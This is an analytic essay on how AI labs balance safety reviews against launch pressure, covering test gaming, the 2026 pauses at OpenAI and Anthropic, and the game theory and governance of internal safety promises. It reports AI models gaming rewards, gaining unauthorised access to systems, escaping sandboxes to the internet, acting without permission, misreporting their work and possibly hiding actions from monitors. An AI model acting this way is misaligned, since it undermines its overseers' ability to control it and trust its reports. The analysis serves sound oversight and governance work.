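When a safety team and a capabilities team want the same chips, they can usually split them, but they can't split a launch. Safety testing starts after the capabilities team has finished its work, so any delay looks like the safety team's fault. The teams can't make up the lost time by working in parallel, and the launch date is often already public, so customers and investors will notice if the company misses it.

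Delays earlier in a model's development can also reduce the time left for testing. Suppose a 45-day release cycle allows 31 days for training and 14 for a safety review. If training takes six days longer than planned and the launch date doesn't move, the review shrinks to eight days even though no one decided to shorten it.

### How much of the cycle a review takes

As release cycles get shorter, a 14-day review takes up a quickly growing share of each one. If the review finds a problem, fixing it adds more time to the cycle.

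| Release cycle | 14-day review | 14-day review and a 21-day fix |
|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 8% | 19% |
| 90 days | 16% | 39% |
| 45 days | 31% | 78% |

To keep the review at 8% of a 45-day cycle, the safety team would have to finish it in three and a half days. Starting the review on snapshots during training helps. The company could also give every fourth release a full review and the other three a three-day check. Reviews would then take 23 of every 180 days, or 13%, instead of 56.

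Fully reviewing only some releases is reasonable only if the releases in between are small updates. A capabilities team could add a little ability each time and put off the full review while the changes add up. The safety team should therefore compare each model with the last one it fully reviewed, and do another full review early if the difference is large.

### Agree the tests before anyone sees the results

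The teams should agree on which tests count, and what result would stop a release, during training, before anyone knows which team's position the results will support. The company policies that METR compared typically call for evaluations during training and both before and after deployment, and set conditions for halting.

Even with a published threshold, the teams have to decide how to apply it. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's Critical level for hacking is to find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The teams must decide which systems to test, how many successes count as "many", and what to do if the answer is unclear. In August 2026, OpenAI took the cautious course and slowed Astra's development once it could not rule out Critical abilities, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra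 model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. It concluded 25 days later that the model had them.

A capabilities lead can game this step by pushing for tests that the current model already passes, and safety staff can do so by adding tests until the model fails one. If each of 20 independent tests has a 5% chance of wrongly failing a harmless model, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. Anyone who adds a test late should have to say what new evidence prompted it, and the person deciding should see how many tests the team ran.

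But a fixed list will miss unexpected problems, as OpenAI found when staff used its model for long-running tasks. The teams could reserve four of the 14 days for open-ended testing and agree beforehand that problems found then count toward the decision too.

### Test the model that will ship

Testers need the final model because late training can change its behaviour. According to OpenAI's system card for o1, its first reasoning model, outside testers in 2024 worked with snapshots from different stages of training. Testing snapshots is a good way to start early, as long as someone repeats the most important tests on the release version.

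The capabilities team can also cheat by choosing among snapshots. Suppose a model passes if it leaves its authorised scope in at most 2 of 200 test runs. A model whose true rate is 3% has about a 6% chance of passing. If the team tests ten such snapshots, the chance that it finds at least one passing snapshot to submit is 46%. The team should have to name the release candidate before the final test.

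The company can also give testers the right model but make it hard to test. In July 2026, outside testers complained that they sometimes had days instead of weeks to test a model, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They often shared one connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, pointed out that companies give this access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them. An internal safety team has a similar problem if the capabilities team controls its access to the model.

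Safety staff can abuse the rule about final models by treating every changed version as a new model. If correcting a typo in the model's instructions restarts a 14-day review, the company may never release anything. The teams should list in advance which changes require repeating the full review and which need only a one-day check.

Testing before public release also doesn't prevent harm that a model causes inside the company. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable misaligned model will already do damage during training or internal tests. The same procedure should therefore apply before a long training run continues and before staff get a new model. OpenAI introduced a mandatory alignment evaluation for Astra before wider internal use. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* goes further and argues for requiring structured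 safety documentation before any frontier RL run continues.

### Record the finding, and put an end date on any delay

Before the launch meeting, testers should write down their conclusion and what they didn't have time to test. Otherwise the conclusion may come to reflect what people at the meeting wanted.

The record should include dismissed warnings. By spring 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments (the tasks and graders it trains models on) faster than it could vet them. An automated system flagged suspicious ones, and a person reviewed each flag. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that reviewers sometimes dismissed correct flags as false alarms, which left flawed environments in training for longer. The reviewers may have been overloaded. If they had to sign each dismissal and give a reason, a colleague could check a sample and find the mistakes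 sooner.

When safety staff ask for a delay, they should state what they will test, how long it will take, and what result would let the model go ahead. Without these details, the request is easy to make and no result can prove it wrong, and an evaluator who fears blame for a disaster has good reason to make it. For example, the team might ask for ten days to run 2,000 long tasks and agree to a release if the model acts outside its assigned scope in fewer than 20 of them. The delay would end after ten days unless the model had failed or the team made a new case for more time.

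Sometimes nobody knows what evidence would be enough, perhaps because the model can tell when it is being tested. The safety team should then say so and stop asking for more days of testing, because another week of the same tests won't help. The executive has to decide how much risk to accept.

### Name who decides

One named executive, or a named substitute, should make the decision by a stated date. If a committee decides, each member can later say that the others seemed comfortable.

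The company also needs to settle whether a launch goes ahead or waits if no decision has been made. If it goes ahead by default, the capabilities team gains by handing over the model late, while a default of waiting lets the safety team gain by reporting late. Waiting is the safer default, but if testing isn't finished by the deadline, the question should go to the executive with whatever evidence exists, so that neither team gains by delaying.

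A dangerous training run needs a much faster decision, so staff on duty must be able to stop it themselves. When a model in training at OpenAI reached the internet on September 20, monitoring flagged it quickly, but the run did not stop until about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. If the company's 30-minute rule for serious alerts covered this one, staff missed the deadline by roughly two hours.

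IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that OpenAI has since built a system called Control Room that can cut off a research job's model outputs within 35 seconds of an order to stop. It works through the shared infrastructure, so it doesn't depend on each research team building its own off switch. But somebody still has to give the order, and people will hesitate if stopping a run on a false alarm could hurt their careers.

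### Record any overruling, with reasons

Executives will sometimes be right to overrule a safety team. The record of the decision should include the team's recommendation in its own words, who rejected it, the real reason, and what evidence would change that person's mind.

After a mistake in April 2025, OpenAI published something close to a written reason for a release decision. Before it released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company went ahead because formal tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good. The updated model flattered people excessively, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and promised to give more weight to testers' impressions. Having a written reason let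 the company see which evidence it had undervalued.

An executive who wants to avoid leaving such a record can persuade the evaluator to soften her recommendation first, and then there is nothing to overrule. Keeping the first draft makes that harder. Safety staff can misuse the record as well, by opposing every launch so that they will have warned about whatever goes wrong. If a safety lead objects to nine releases out of ten, her objections tell the executive very little about which one is dangerous. (The releases that caused no trouble don't prove her wrong, since luck or good safeguards may explain them.)

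### Rushed testing at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. Two months later, *The Washington Post* reported that members of the safety team had felt pressure to rush the tests to meet the launch date. One source said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper the team had squeezed its tests into one week but considered them sufficient. A spokeswoman denied that OpenAI had cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for staff.

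*The Wall Street Journal* added that September that executives had wanted to launch before Google's developer conference, and that an analysis after the launch had found the model more persuasive than OpenAI's internal standards allowed. OpenAI's system card, published about three months after the launch, rated the model's persuasiveness as medium, and the company's framework permitted release at that level. The sources were mostly anonymous, but the Preparedness team member confirmed the most important fact, the one-week test.

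The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that test periods were shrinking. Someone who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, recalled that some dangerous abilities came to light only two months into testing. A 14-day review would have missed them. The newspaper also reported that OpenAI had run some safety tests on earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI replied that those versions were basically identical to the released ones and that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation is a good reason to spend less time on routine tests, but it is a less convincing reason to shorten the search for abilities that people discover only after weeks of trying things.

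### What Anthropic stopped in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. That same month, it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks that had no reviewer. The model had also learned to pile up disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to an earlier snapshot and changed the training environments before continuing.

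In April the company froze all changes to its main RL environments for about a month because it had a backlog of flagged environments and had found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought. Staff rebuilt the system and flagged more than 10% of the environments, which could return only after repairs.

Also in early April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers temporarily left pretraining or RL to work on safeguards and security, and the product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before it could return to its old work, and most had done so by early summer. If the engineers averaged ten weeks on this, Anthropic gave up about 29 person-years of product work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026)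 reported the reassignment together with the pauses that followed incidents in July, but according to Anthropic, the reassignment came three months earlier.

On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests run by a third party. It paused outside hacking evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and stopped training those models in higher-risk RL environments for several weeks. By August 31, most of the RL training had resumed, though some environments still needed human review.

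Anthropic was slow to tell the public about its own pause. On August 19, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic disclosed its pause twelve days later. It was narrower than OpenAI's and had probably already begun when Axios published.

### What OpenAI stopped in 2026

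In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and also broke into four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI first stopped its most advanced models from running in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet, then decided case by case what could resume. Next, it paused RL training for two weeks. It restarted its largest planned run on August 28, once new safety and security requirements were in place, but kept some smaller experiments on hold. The company said the cost to its research was great but gave no figure. In its technical report on the attack, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

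Astra had no part in the attack. OpenAI slowed Astra's development because of internal evaluations, then declared on September 1 that its safeguards were good enough for release. Its evidence included a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving their task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to do so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, the UK AI Security Institute found that Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks on software suppliers in simulations. Both results can be right because the tests were different, but anyone who based a release decision on OpenAI's test alone would have thought Astra was safer than it was.

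After the escape on September 20, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and stopped all use of them with tools. On September 28, it said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In tests, the model sometimes continued with projects without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, and misreported what it had done. It was also less "lazy" than its predecessor, meaning it was less inclined to give up on hard tasks. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said anything to do with safety and alignment involved a trade-off (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Persistence makes a model more useful, but it can also lead the model to exceed limits it should respect.

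The decision came on the eve of OpenAI's developer conference and on the day Anthropic launched its new model Sonnet 5.5. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions. OpenAI therefore lost a launch but not all of its spending on the model.

### Developments since October

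On October 1, OpenAI resumed RL training and internal use of its most advanced models after an 11-day pause. Before restarting, it set teams of agents to break out of its research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws, escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws and said it had found no route that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out that a determined agent could do so.

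OpenAI did not announce the restart until October 23, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*, so outsiders could not question it for three weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research had published a separate review from earlier in the year. They had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but that they had not verified this.

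In November, OpenAI said that its new requirements for evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training would slow its releases. More than two dozen sources told Axios that month about growing alarm over unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, employees said they feared executives would choose profit over safety, and some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models. Anthropic replied that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security.

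On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring all developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that they wrote that the September pause had put OpenAI at a competitive disadvantage. A common rule would reduce that disadvantage because rivals would also have to wait. But companies could use the proposal as an excuse to wait until everyone agrees, so each should keep its own procedure in the meantime.

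### Whether it takes a public incident

The events of 2026 can be read as evidence that AI companies now stop profitable work in response to safety findings or, more sceptically, that they do so only after the public has learned of an incident.

| Decision | What prompted it | Public incident first? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic discards three days of training (February) | Signs of reward hacking | No |
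| Anthropic freezes changes to RL environments (April) | Flawed environments and accidental training on chains of thought | No |
| Anthropic moves about 150 product engineers (April) | Its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences | No |
| OpenAI pauses internal use of a long-running model (by July) | Failures that staff saw in use | Probably not |
| OpenAI slows Astra's development (August) | Internal hacking evaluations | Yes, though with other models |
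| OpenAI pauses RL training (August) | The Hugging Face attack and the evidence about Astra | Yes |
| Anthropic pauses higher-risk RL environments (August) | Unauthorised access during outside tests | Yes |
| OpenAI pauses training for 11 days (September) | A model's escape to the internet | Yes, though OpenAI acted before this escape was public |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | Internal alignment tests | Yes, though with other models |

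Companies sometimes act on warnings that only their own staff have seen, so the sceptical reading is wrong if it means they never do. Anthropic acted on such warnings three times before its July incidents. Stopping most new product features for weeks was expensive, and so was giving up the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra while a rival was launching its own model. OpenAI's behaviour seems to have changed, since it had earlier launched GPT-4o on schedule after a week of tests.

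But several of these decisions also served the companies' commercial interests. Customers don't want a coding model that cheats or lies about its work, and a company whose model weights are stolen loses much of its value. Discarding three days of training was a small loss. Anthropic didn't publish its account of February and April until August 31, when it had good reason to look careful. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in the week of a Senate hearing on rogue AI, while Florida's attorney general was asking a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks. Another incident would have been very hard to defend if the model that caused it had already failed OpenAI's own tests.

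The case for the first reading is therefore good for 2026 but weak for a quieter year, when nobody outside is watching. The companies' accounts also leave out most of the warnings that executives heard and rejected. Five pauses after six serious warnings would suggest that safety staff have real influence, but five after 60 would suggest that executives usually overrule them. If each company recorded these decisions, an outside auditor could publish the number of warnings and pauses without revealing anything about the models.

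## How agreements survive new leaders, new pay and new owners

Suppose a research lead agrees to give the safety team every model snapshot two weeks before a release, but nobody writes the agreement down. He keeps his word because he will need the team's help next month, and the team trusts him because he kept it last time. Most promises between safety and capabilities teams are like this. They last while the people who made them are still around and still gain by keeping them, so a new boss or a bonus for launching on time can end one without anyone intending to.

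### What keeps an unwritten promise

Economists study such promises with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose in every round whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets R. A player who breaks a promise while the other keeps it gets T, more than R. If neither cooperates, each gets P, less than R. In a single round, a player always gets more by breaking the promise. If the game continues and the betrayed player never cooperates again, the player who broke the promise gains T − R once and loses R − P in every later round.

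The result depends on how much a player cares about later rounds. Let w be the weight on the next round compared with this one. At a weight of 0.9, a benefit is worth 90% as much if it comes one round later and 81% as much if it comes two rounds later. All the later losses then add up to w(R − P)/(1 − w), and they outweigh or equal the gain from cheating when

w ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With T = 10, R = 6 and P = 5, a player who breaks a promise gains 4 now and loses 1 in every later round. Cooperation can last if w is at least 0.8.

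Now suppose that leaders can change. Both players have a discount factor of 0.95, meaning they would value the next round at 95% of this one if the understanding were certain to last. In each round there is a chance h that a new leader arrives and ignores the understanding, which lowers the weight on the next round to 0.95(1 − h). Cooperation fails once h passes about 16%, or about 12% if competition raises T to 11.

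| Illustrative change | T | R | P | Weight needed | Highest h |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 6 | 5 | 0.80 | 16% |
| A rival's launch makes cheating more tempting | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 12% |
| The company does better without cooperation | 10 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.89 | 6% |
| Managers lose part of a bonus if they break a promise | 8 | 6 | 5 | 0.67 | 30% |

If a round is one quarter and research leads stay for two years on average, a new lead arrives about once every eight rounds. If every new lead ignores what the last one agreed, h is 12.5%, which is just enough to end cooperation when T is 11. If only half of them do, h is about 6% and cooperation survives easily.

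The main flaw in this picture is its assumption that the players are equals. Management decides what both teams gain and lose, and it can move people or close a team. Members of the safety team can do little to punish a broken promise except complain or leave, because they can't decently stop testing models or hide what they find. A company may do nearly as well without its safety team's trust if its customers don't notice the difference, as in the third row of the table.

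The game also assumes that both players expect to keep playing. If they knew which round was the last, each would cheat in it, and then they would have no reason to cooperate in the round before. Some staff at these companies expect a model to take over most AI research within a few years. A research lead who thinks the next model will be the last one that matters has little reason to preserve a relationship for later.

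### Promises that no court would enforce

In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002), George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin J. Murphy analysed relational contracts, which are informal agreements that people keep because they value the future relationship. These agreements can depend on things that only the people involved can judge. For example, a safety lead usually knows whether the capabilities team reported an odd result promptly, but would struggle to prove it in court.

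*Informal Authority in Organizations* (1999), an earlier paper by the same economists, argues that decision rights inside a firm are only lent, because the boss can always overrule a subordinate. An executive who lets the safety team delay launches can therefore take that power back. He has a reason not to, because nobody would believe him the next time he gave a team such a power.

Gibbons and Rebecca Henderson added in *Relational Contracts and Organizational Capabilities* (2012) that people need to understand a promise as well as believe it. One of their examples is Toyota, where an assembly worker who sees a problem can pull a cord to call for help and, if necessary, stop the line. She has to trust that nobody will punish her for pulling it, and she has to know which problems justify stopping the line. They argued that a company can win trust quickly, but that a shared understanding may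 take years because people build it from particular cases.

A change of leader can damage an agreement even if the new leader is honest. A safety team may have learned over six releases what its old research chief meant by "a serious concern". His successor might use the same words for something else, and neither side will find out until a launch depends on it. OpenAI's Superalignment pledge was ambiguous from the start, since nobody told the team how to calculate its 20% of compute.

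### The departures that created Anthropic

Dario Amodei was a vice president of research at OpenAI, and his sister Daniela was vice president of safety and policy. They and five colleagues left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Observer's *11 Executives Driving Anthropic’s Meteoric Rise in the A.I. Boom* (2025) attributes the split to disagreements about AI safety. The founders gave the same reason, according to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, and said they wanted to build a company that put safety first from the beginning. OpenAI declined to comment to Vox.

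The departures of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI and their stated reason for leaving are well documented, but the promises that OpenAI's leaders supposedly broke are not. Anthropic disputes reports that the founders first tried to push out Sam Altman. The group included senior people from both research and safety, so a quarrel between the two teams is unlikely to explain why they left. It is more likely that they had lost confidence in the leaders above both teams, though this is an inference.

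Leaving was the strongest punishment Anthropic's founders could impose on OpenAI, but they took their working relationships with them and built a competitor. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) describes the two companies as neck and neck. Every promise to delay a launch has since been harder for OpenAI to keep, because a rival founded by its former staff may launch first.

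### A board that used its power and lost

OpenAI's board seemed well placed to enforce the company's promises. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) explains that the board belonged to a nonprofit that controlled the business, and that most of its members had no financial stake. The board's main duty was to ensure safe AI, and it could fire the chief executive, Sam Altman. It did so on November 17, 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with its members. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees then signed a letter calling for his return. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him lost their seats.

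Salib writes that the board did not trust Altman to share information relevant to safety. That may be right, but the board's statement did not mention safety, and Emmett Shear, who ran the company for part of that week, denied that a specific disagreement about safety was the cause. We also don't know how far money influenced the staff. They were soon to have the chance to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the deal was in doubt without Altman. Many may simply have thought that the board had behaved badly, since it explained so little.

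Whatever the motives, the directors had a legal right they could not use without losing most of the company's staff. A board that wants to enforce a promise needs enough staff support to survive doing so. It can build that support by telling employees beforehand which promises it will enforce and how.

### OpenAI's safety leaders since 2024

| When | What changed at OpenAI | Public explanation |
|---|---|---|
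| May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left, and Superalignment closed | Leike blamed the company's priorities; Sutskever said he was confident in OpenAI and had a personal project |
| July 2024 | Aleksander Madry stopped leading Preparedness | OpenAI moved him to research on reasoning |
| October 2024 | Miles Brundage left, and his AGI readiness team closed | He wanted independence and more freedom to publish |
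| Spring 2025 | The next head of Preparedness left the role | He became an intern on a healthcare team |
| Early 2026 | Mission Alignment closed | Its members joined other teams |
| July 2026 | Johannes Heidecke left as safety teams moved under research | OpenAI said faster releases needed closer coordination |
| July 2026 | Another head of Preparedness moved to other work | OpenAI denied that it had disbanded the team |
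| By August 2026 | Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, and Josh Achiam, the former head of Mission Alignment, left | None reported |

Leike's departure was a protest by his own account, but there is much less evidence that the others on this list left in protest. Brundage said OpenAI had offered to support his new work, and told colleagues that people tend to overestimate the downsides of raising concerns. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit*, which reports the latest departures, warns that it would be unfair to assume a shared disagreement without evidence.

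The turnover could weaken unwritten promises even if everyone left happily. Three people stopped leading Preparedness in the 11 quarters between October 2023 and July 2026, a rate of about 27% a quarter. If half the understandings lapsed with each change of leader, h would be about 14%. In the example above, cooperation would survive at that level of h if T were 10, but not if competition had raised T to 11.

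Closing a team does more damage to its agreements than replacing its leader. When Preparedness got a new leader, its other members could tell them what the research teams had promised. The AGI readiness team's members went to several teams, so nobody took over any agreements the team had made.

### Anthropic's rewritten promise

Anthropic rewrote its safety framework in February 2026, while its founders still ran the company. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the 2023 version, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety procedures can't keep up. The new version has no such general requirement.

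Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) still contains two promises to delay models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it can't yet match its competitors' safety and has strong evidence that all the relevant ones can make that argument. But neither promise applies if even one close competitor is careless, which is when a capabilities team will push hardest to continue.

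Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because tests often couldn't show whether a model had passed a threshold, governments had done little, and a company acting alone might be unable to build the safeguards for later models. It also told Business Insider that "heightened competition" had played a part, according to Firstpost. In the game's terms, competition had raised T. The trouble with thresholds was closer to what Gibbons and Henderson meant by a lack of clarity.

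The rewrite also involved a newcomer changing a promise he had inherited. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Holden Karnofsky, who led the work, had not been at Anthropic when it made the original commitments. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that people could easily have thought the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". In the discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a critic called the move from an unconditional policy to a conditional one massive, and a commenter recalled Anthropic employees describing the old version as an explicit commitment that people should hold them to.

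Karnofsky is right about the wording, but a promise also includes what people reasonably took it to mean. If a researcher joined Anthropic, or argued less hard over a particular launch, because she believed the company would pause, its right to amend the policy doesn't make up for what she gave up. Still, Anthropic announced and explained the change, which thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* showed more integrity than silently breaking the commitments later. GovAI points out that the old policy also gave staff a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

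Anthropic's old policy made certain safeguards a condition of launching a model, which the company says pushed it to develop them faster. It now hopes to get the same effect from a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals on which it publicly grades itself. The company admits that this work needs sacrifices from several teams and can conflict with commercial priorities. By April 2026 it had launched a set of ambitious security projects and finished an internal report on data retention, meeting two goals that are useful but easier than holding back a model.

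After dropping the pledge, Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remained free to pause development whenever it thought this appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. That summer it stopped training unreleased models in its higher-risk RL environments for several weeks, after Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But Anthropic is not obliged to use this freedom, so staff now depend on its leaders choosing to pause.

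### What pay changes

Equity gives both teams a stake in the company's value, which isn't the same as a stake in safety. It can still help cooperation by keeping people in their jobs, because people who know they will still be colleagues in two years have more reason to keep promises. In 2025, Anthropic let staff with at least two years' service sell up to 20% of their shares, capped at $2 million each, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*.

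Shares that staff can sell on an exchange work differently because everyone can see what a delay costs. A safety researcher with 20,000 Anthropic shares, worth about $1.94 million at the close of the first day's trading, would lose about $97,000 on paper if she recommended a delay and the price fell 5%. She may accept that loss, but every colleague who holds shares would have to accept one too, and they may know who asked for the delay. But being rich also makes it easier to resign, which makes a threat to leave more believable.

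A company can also use equity to keep former staff quiet. OpenAI used to require departing staff to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise it, or lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, refused in 2024 and expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Few people would have given up that much, so for years the company had little reason to fear that former staff would reveal a broken promise. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public.

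Bonuses for meeting a launch date raise T. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for a task that is easy to measure can draw effort away from one that isn't. Hardly anyone can check how freely an engineer shared her doubts about a grader, so a bonus tied to an easily checked launch date can discourage her from sharing them. It would be better to pay the bonus for a release that has passed its review, and to hold part of it back for a year in case the team turns out to have withheld something.

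Promotion criteria have a similar effect over a longer period. If capabilities managers are promoted for launching products, one who lends an engineer to the safety team for a month hurts his own chances of promotion. The company could count such help when it considers him for promotion, using records such as whether he delivered snapshots on the agreed dates. Asking the two teams to rate each other would encourage them to give each other good ratings regardless of merit. Promoting safety staff for the number of problems they report encourages false alarms, so managers should ask how many of the problems were real and how clearly the staff described them.

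Revenue targets make a short delay look more expensive than it is. Suppose a new model is expected to bring in $50 million a week. A two-week delay cuts that quarter's revenue by $100 million, and a manager whose target stays the same has to make up the difference elsewhere. If the company lowers his target by $100 million whenever a documented safety problem delays a launch, he has much less reason to fight the delay. The company still loses money, but its executives bear the loss rather than a manager who can avoid it by hurrying the tests.

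### Anthropic's new shareholders

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. The company sold them at $83, and they closed the day at $97.17. The sale and a private placement together raised over $107 billion. WGCU reports that the seven founders sold more than 23 million shares of their own, worth about $1.9 billion at the offer price.

Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic has commitments of about $895 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure, of which about $70 billion falls due within a year. That $70 billion is about 86% of Anthropic's annualised revenue, which was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*. This gives the company a strong reason to keep launching models. But it could still pay its bills if one model were a few months late, since thezvi's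 *Anthropic Files Its S-1* calculates that it had about $131 billion in hand before the listing.

Anthropic's ordinary shareholders can't vote the founders out. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* reports that a company controlled by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on general matters. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 13%, and both sell it computing capacity, so they have more influence as suppliers than as voters. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns investors that its decisions may conflict with their financial interests.

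In his Los Angeles Times commentary *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026), Michael Hiltzik concludes that the public has to trust the founders to do the right thing. The new owners can't force the founders to keep or break a promise about safety. The founders also have a large financial stake, which Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026) puts at nearly $150 billion combined at the offer price. They have pledged 80% of their wealth to charity, which reduces the temptation to break a promise for personal gain, but someone who hopes to do good with the money also wants the shares to rise.

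On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its models were safe, and that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure" (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*, 2026). He also said that the people who had made the models so capable would have to spend more of their effort checking them. Capabilities staff could reasonably expect him to ask this of them.

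Amodei's promise fits awkwardly with Anthropic's other documents. The February policy makes delay depend partly on competitors, and thezvi reads the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow its development alone. The statements are compatible if Amodei meant that the company is free to wait and intends to, but that would describe his own plans and would not bind his successors. No one has yet seen how Anthropic behaves when a safety problem threatens its share price, so any claim that the listing has changed its conduct is a guess. OpenAI may soon face the same pressures, since it is reportedly considering a listing in 2027.

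### What makes a promise last

Writing a promise down helps mainly by making it clear and attaching it to a job instead of a person. "The head of research gives the safety team each release candidate 14 days before launch" still applies when someone new becomes head of research. The safety team's authority still depends on the chief executive, who can withdraw the promise but has to do so openly.

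Good formal terms can also destroy informal cooperation, as Baker, Gibbons and Murphy found in 1994, because each side has less to lose if the informal part breaks down. Suppose a written minimum of compute lowers T from 10 to 8 but raises P from 5 to 5.5. The weight needed is (8 − 6)/(8 − 5.5), which is still 0.8. The minimum has made a breakdown less harmful but no less likely. Teams should therefore write down the few things that matter most, such as access, compute and review time, rather than every courtesy they expect from each other.

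Publishing a commitment lets customers, journalists and future employees see a breach, which gives the company more reason to keep it. Loud criticism didn't stop Anthropic's rewrite, but publication did make the company explain itself, and it has since published each new version with the changes marked. Not all of the changes have weakened its commitments. In April 2026, the company gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request external reviews of its risk reports.

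The rule for changing a commitment matters as much as its content. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The new text can take effect the day it appears. In May 2025 the company narrowed the range of insiders its next security level had to stop, eight days before it released the first model that needed that level. The change may have been sensible, but a safety team can't rely on a standard that executives can adjust just before a launch. A company could require 90 days' notice for any weakening and apply the old rules to models already in training. It could allow exceptions for emergencies if the board approved each exception and published its reasons.

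Board duties outlast any executive, but they depend on who chooses the directors. Under Delaware law, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' interests against the public benefit, so they may put safety first but don't have to. The trust can elect a majority of the board but can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. That majority is also weaker than it sounds, because the seventh director, who could break a tie, needs the consent of a committee that the founders are expected to control, as Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports. According to thezvi, the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and it gains real control only after enough founders have left. He also thinks the trust looks designed for good corporate governance rather than AI safety. A board could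 partly make up for this by taking on specific duties, such as approving any cut to the safety team's compute or the removal of the team's head.

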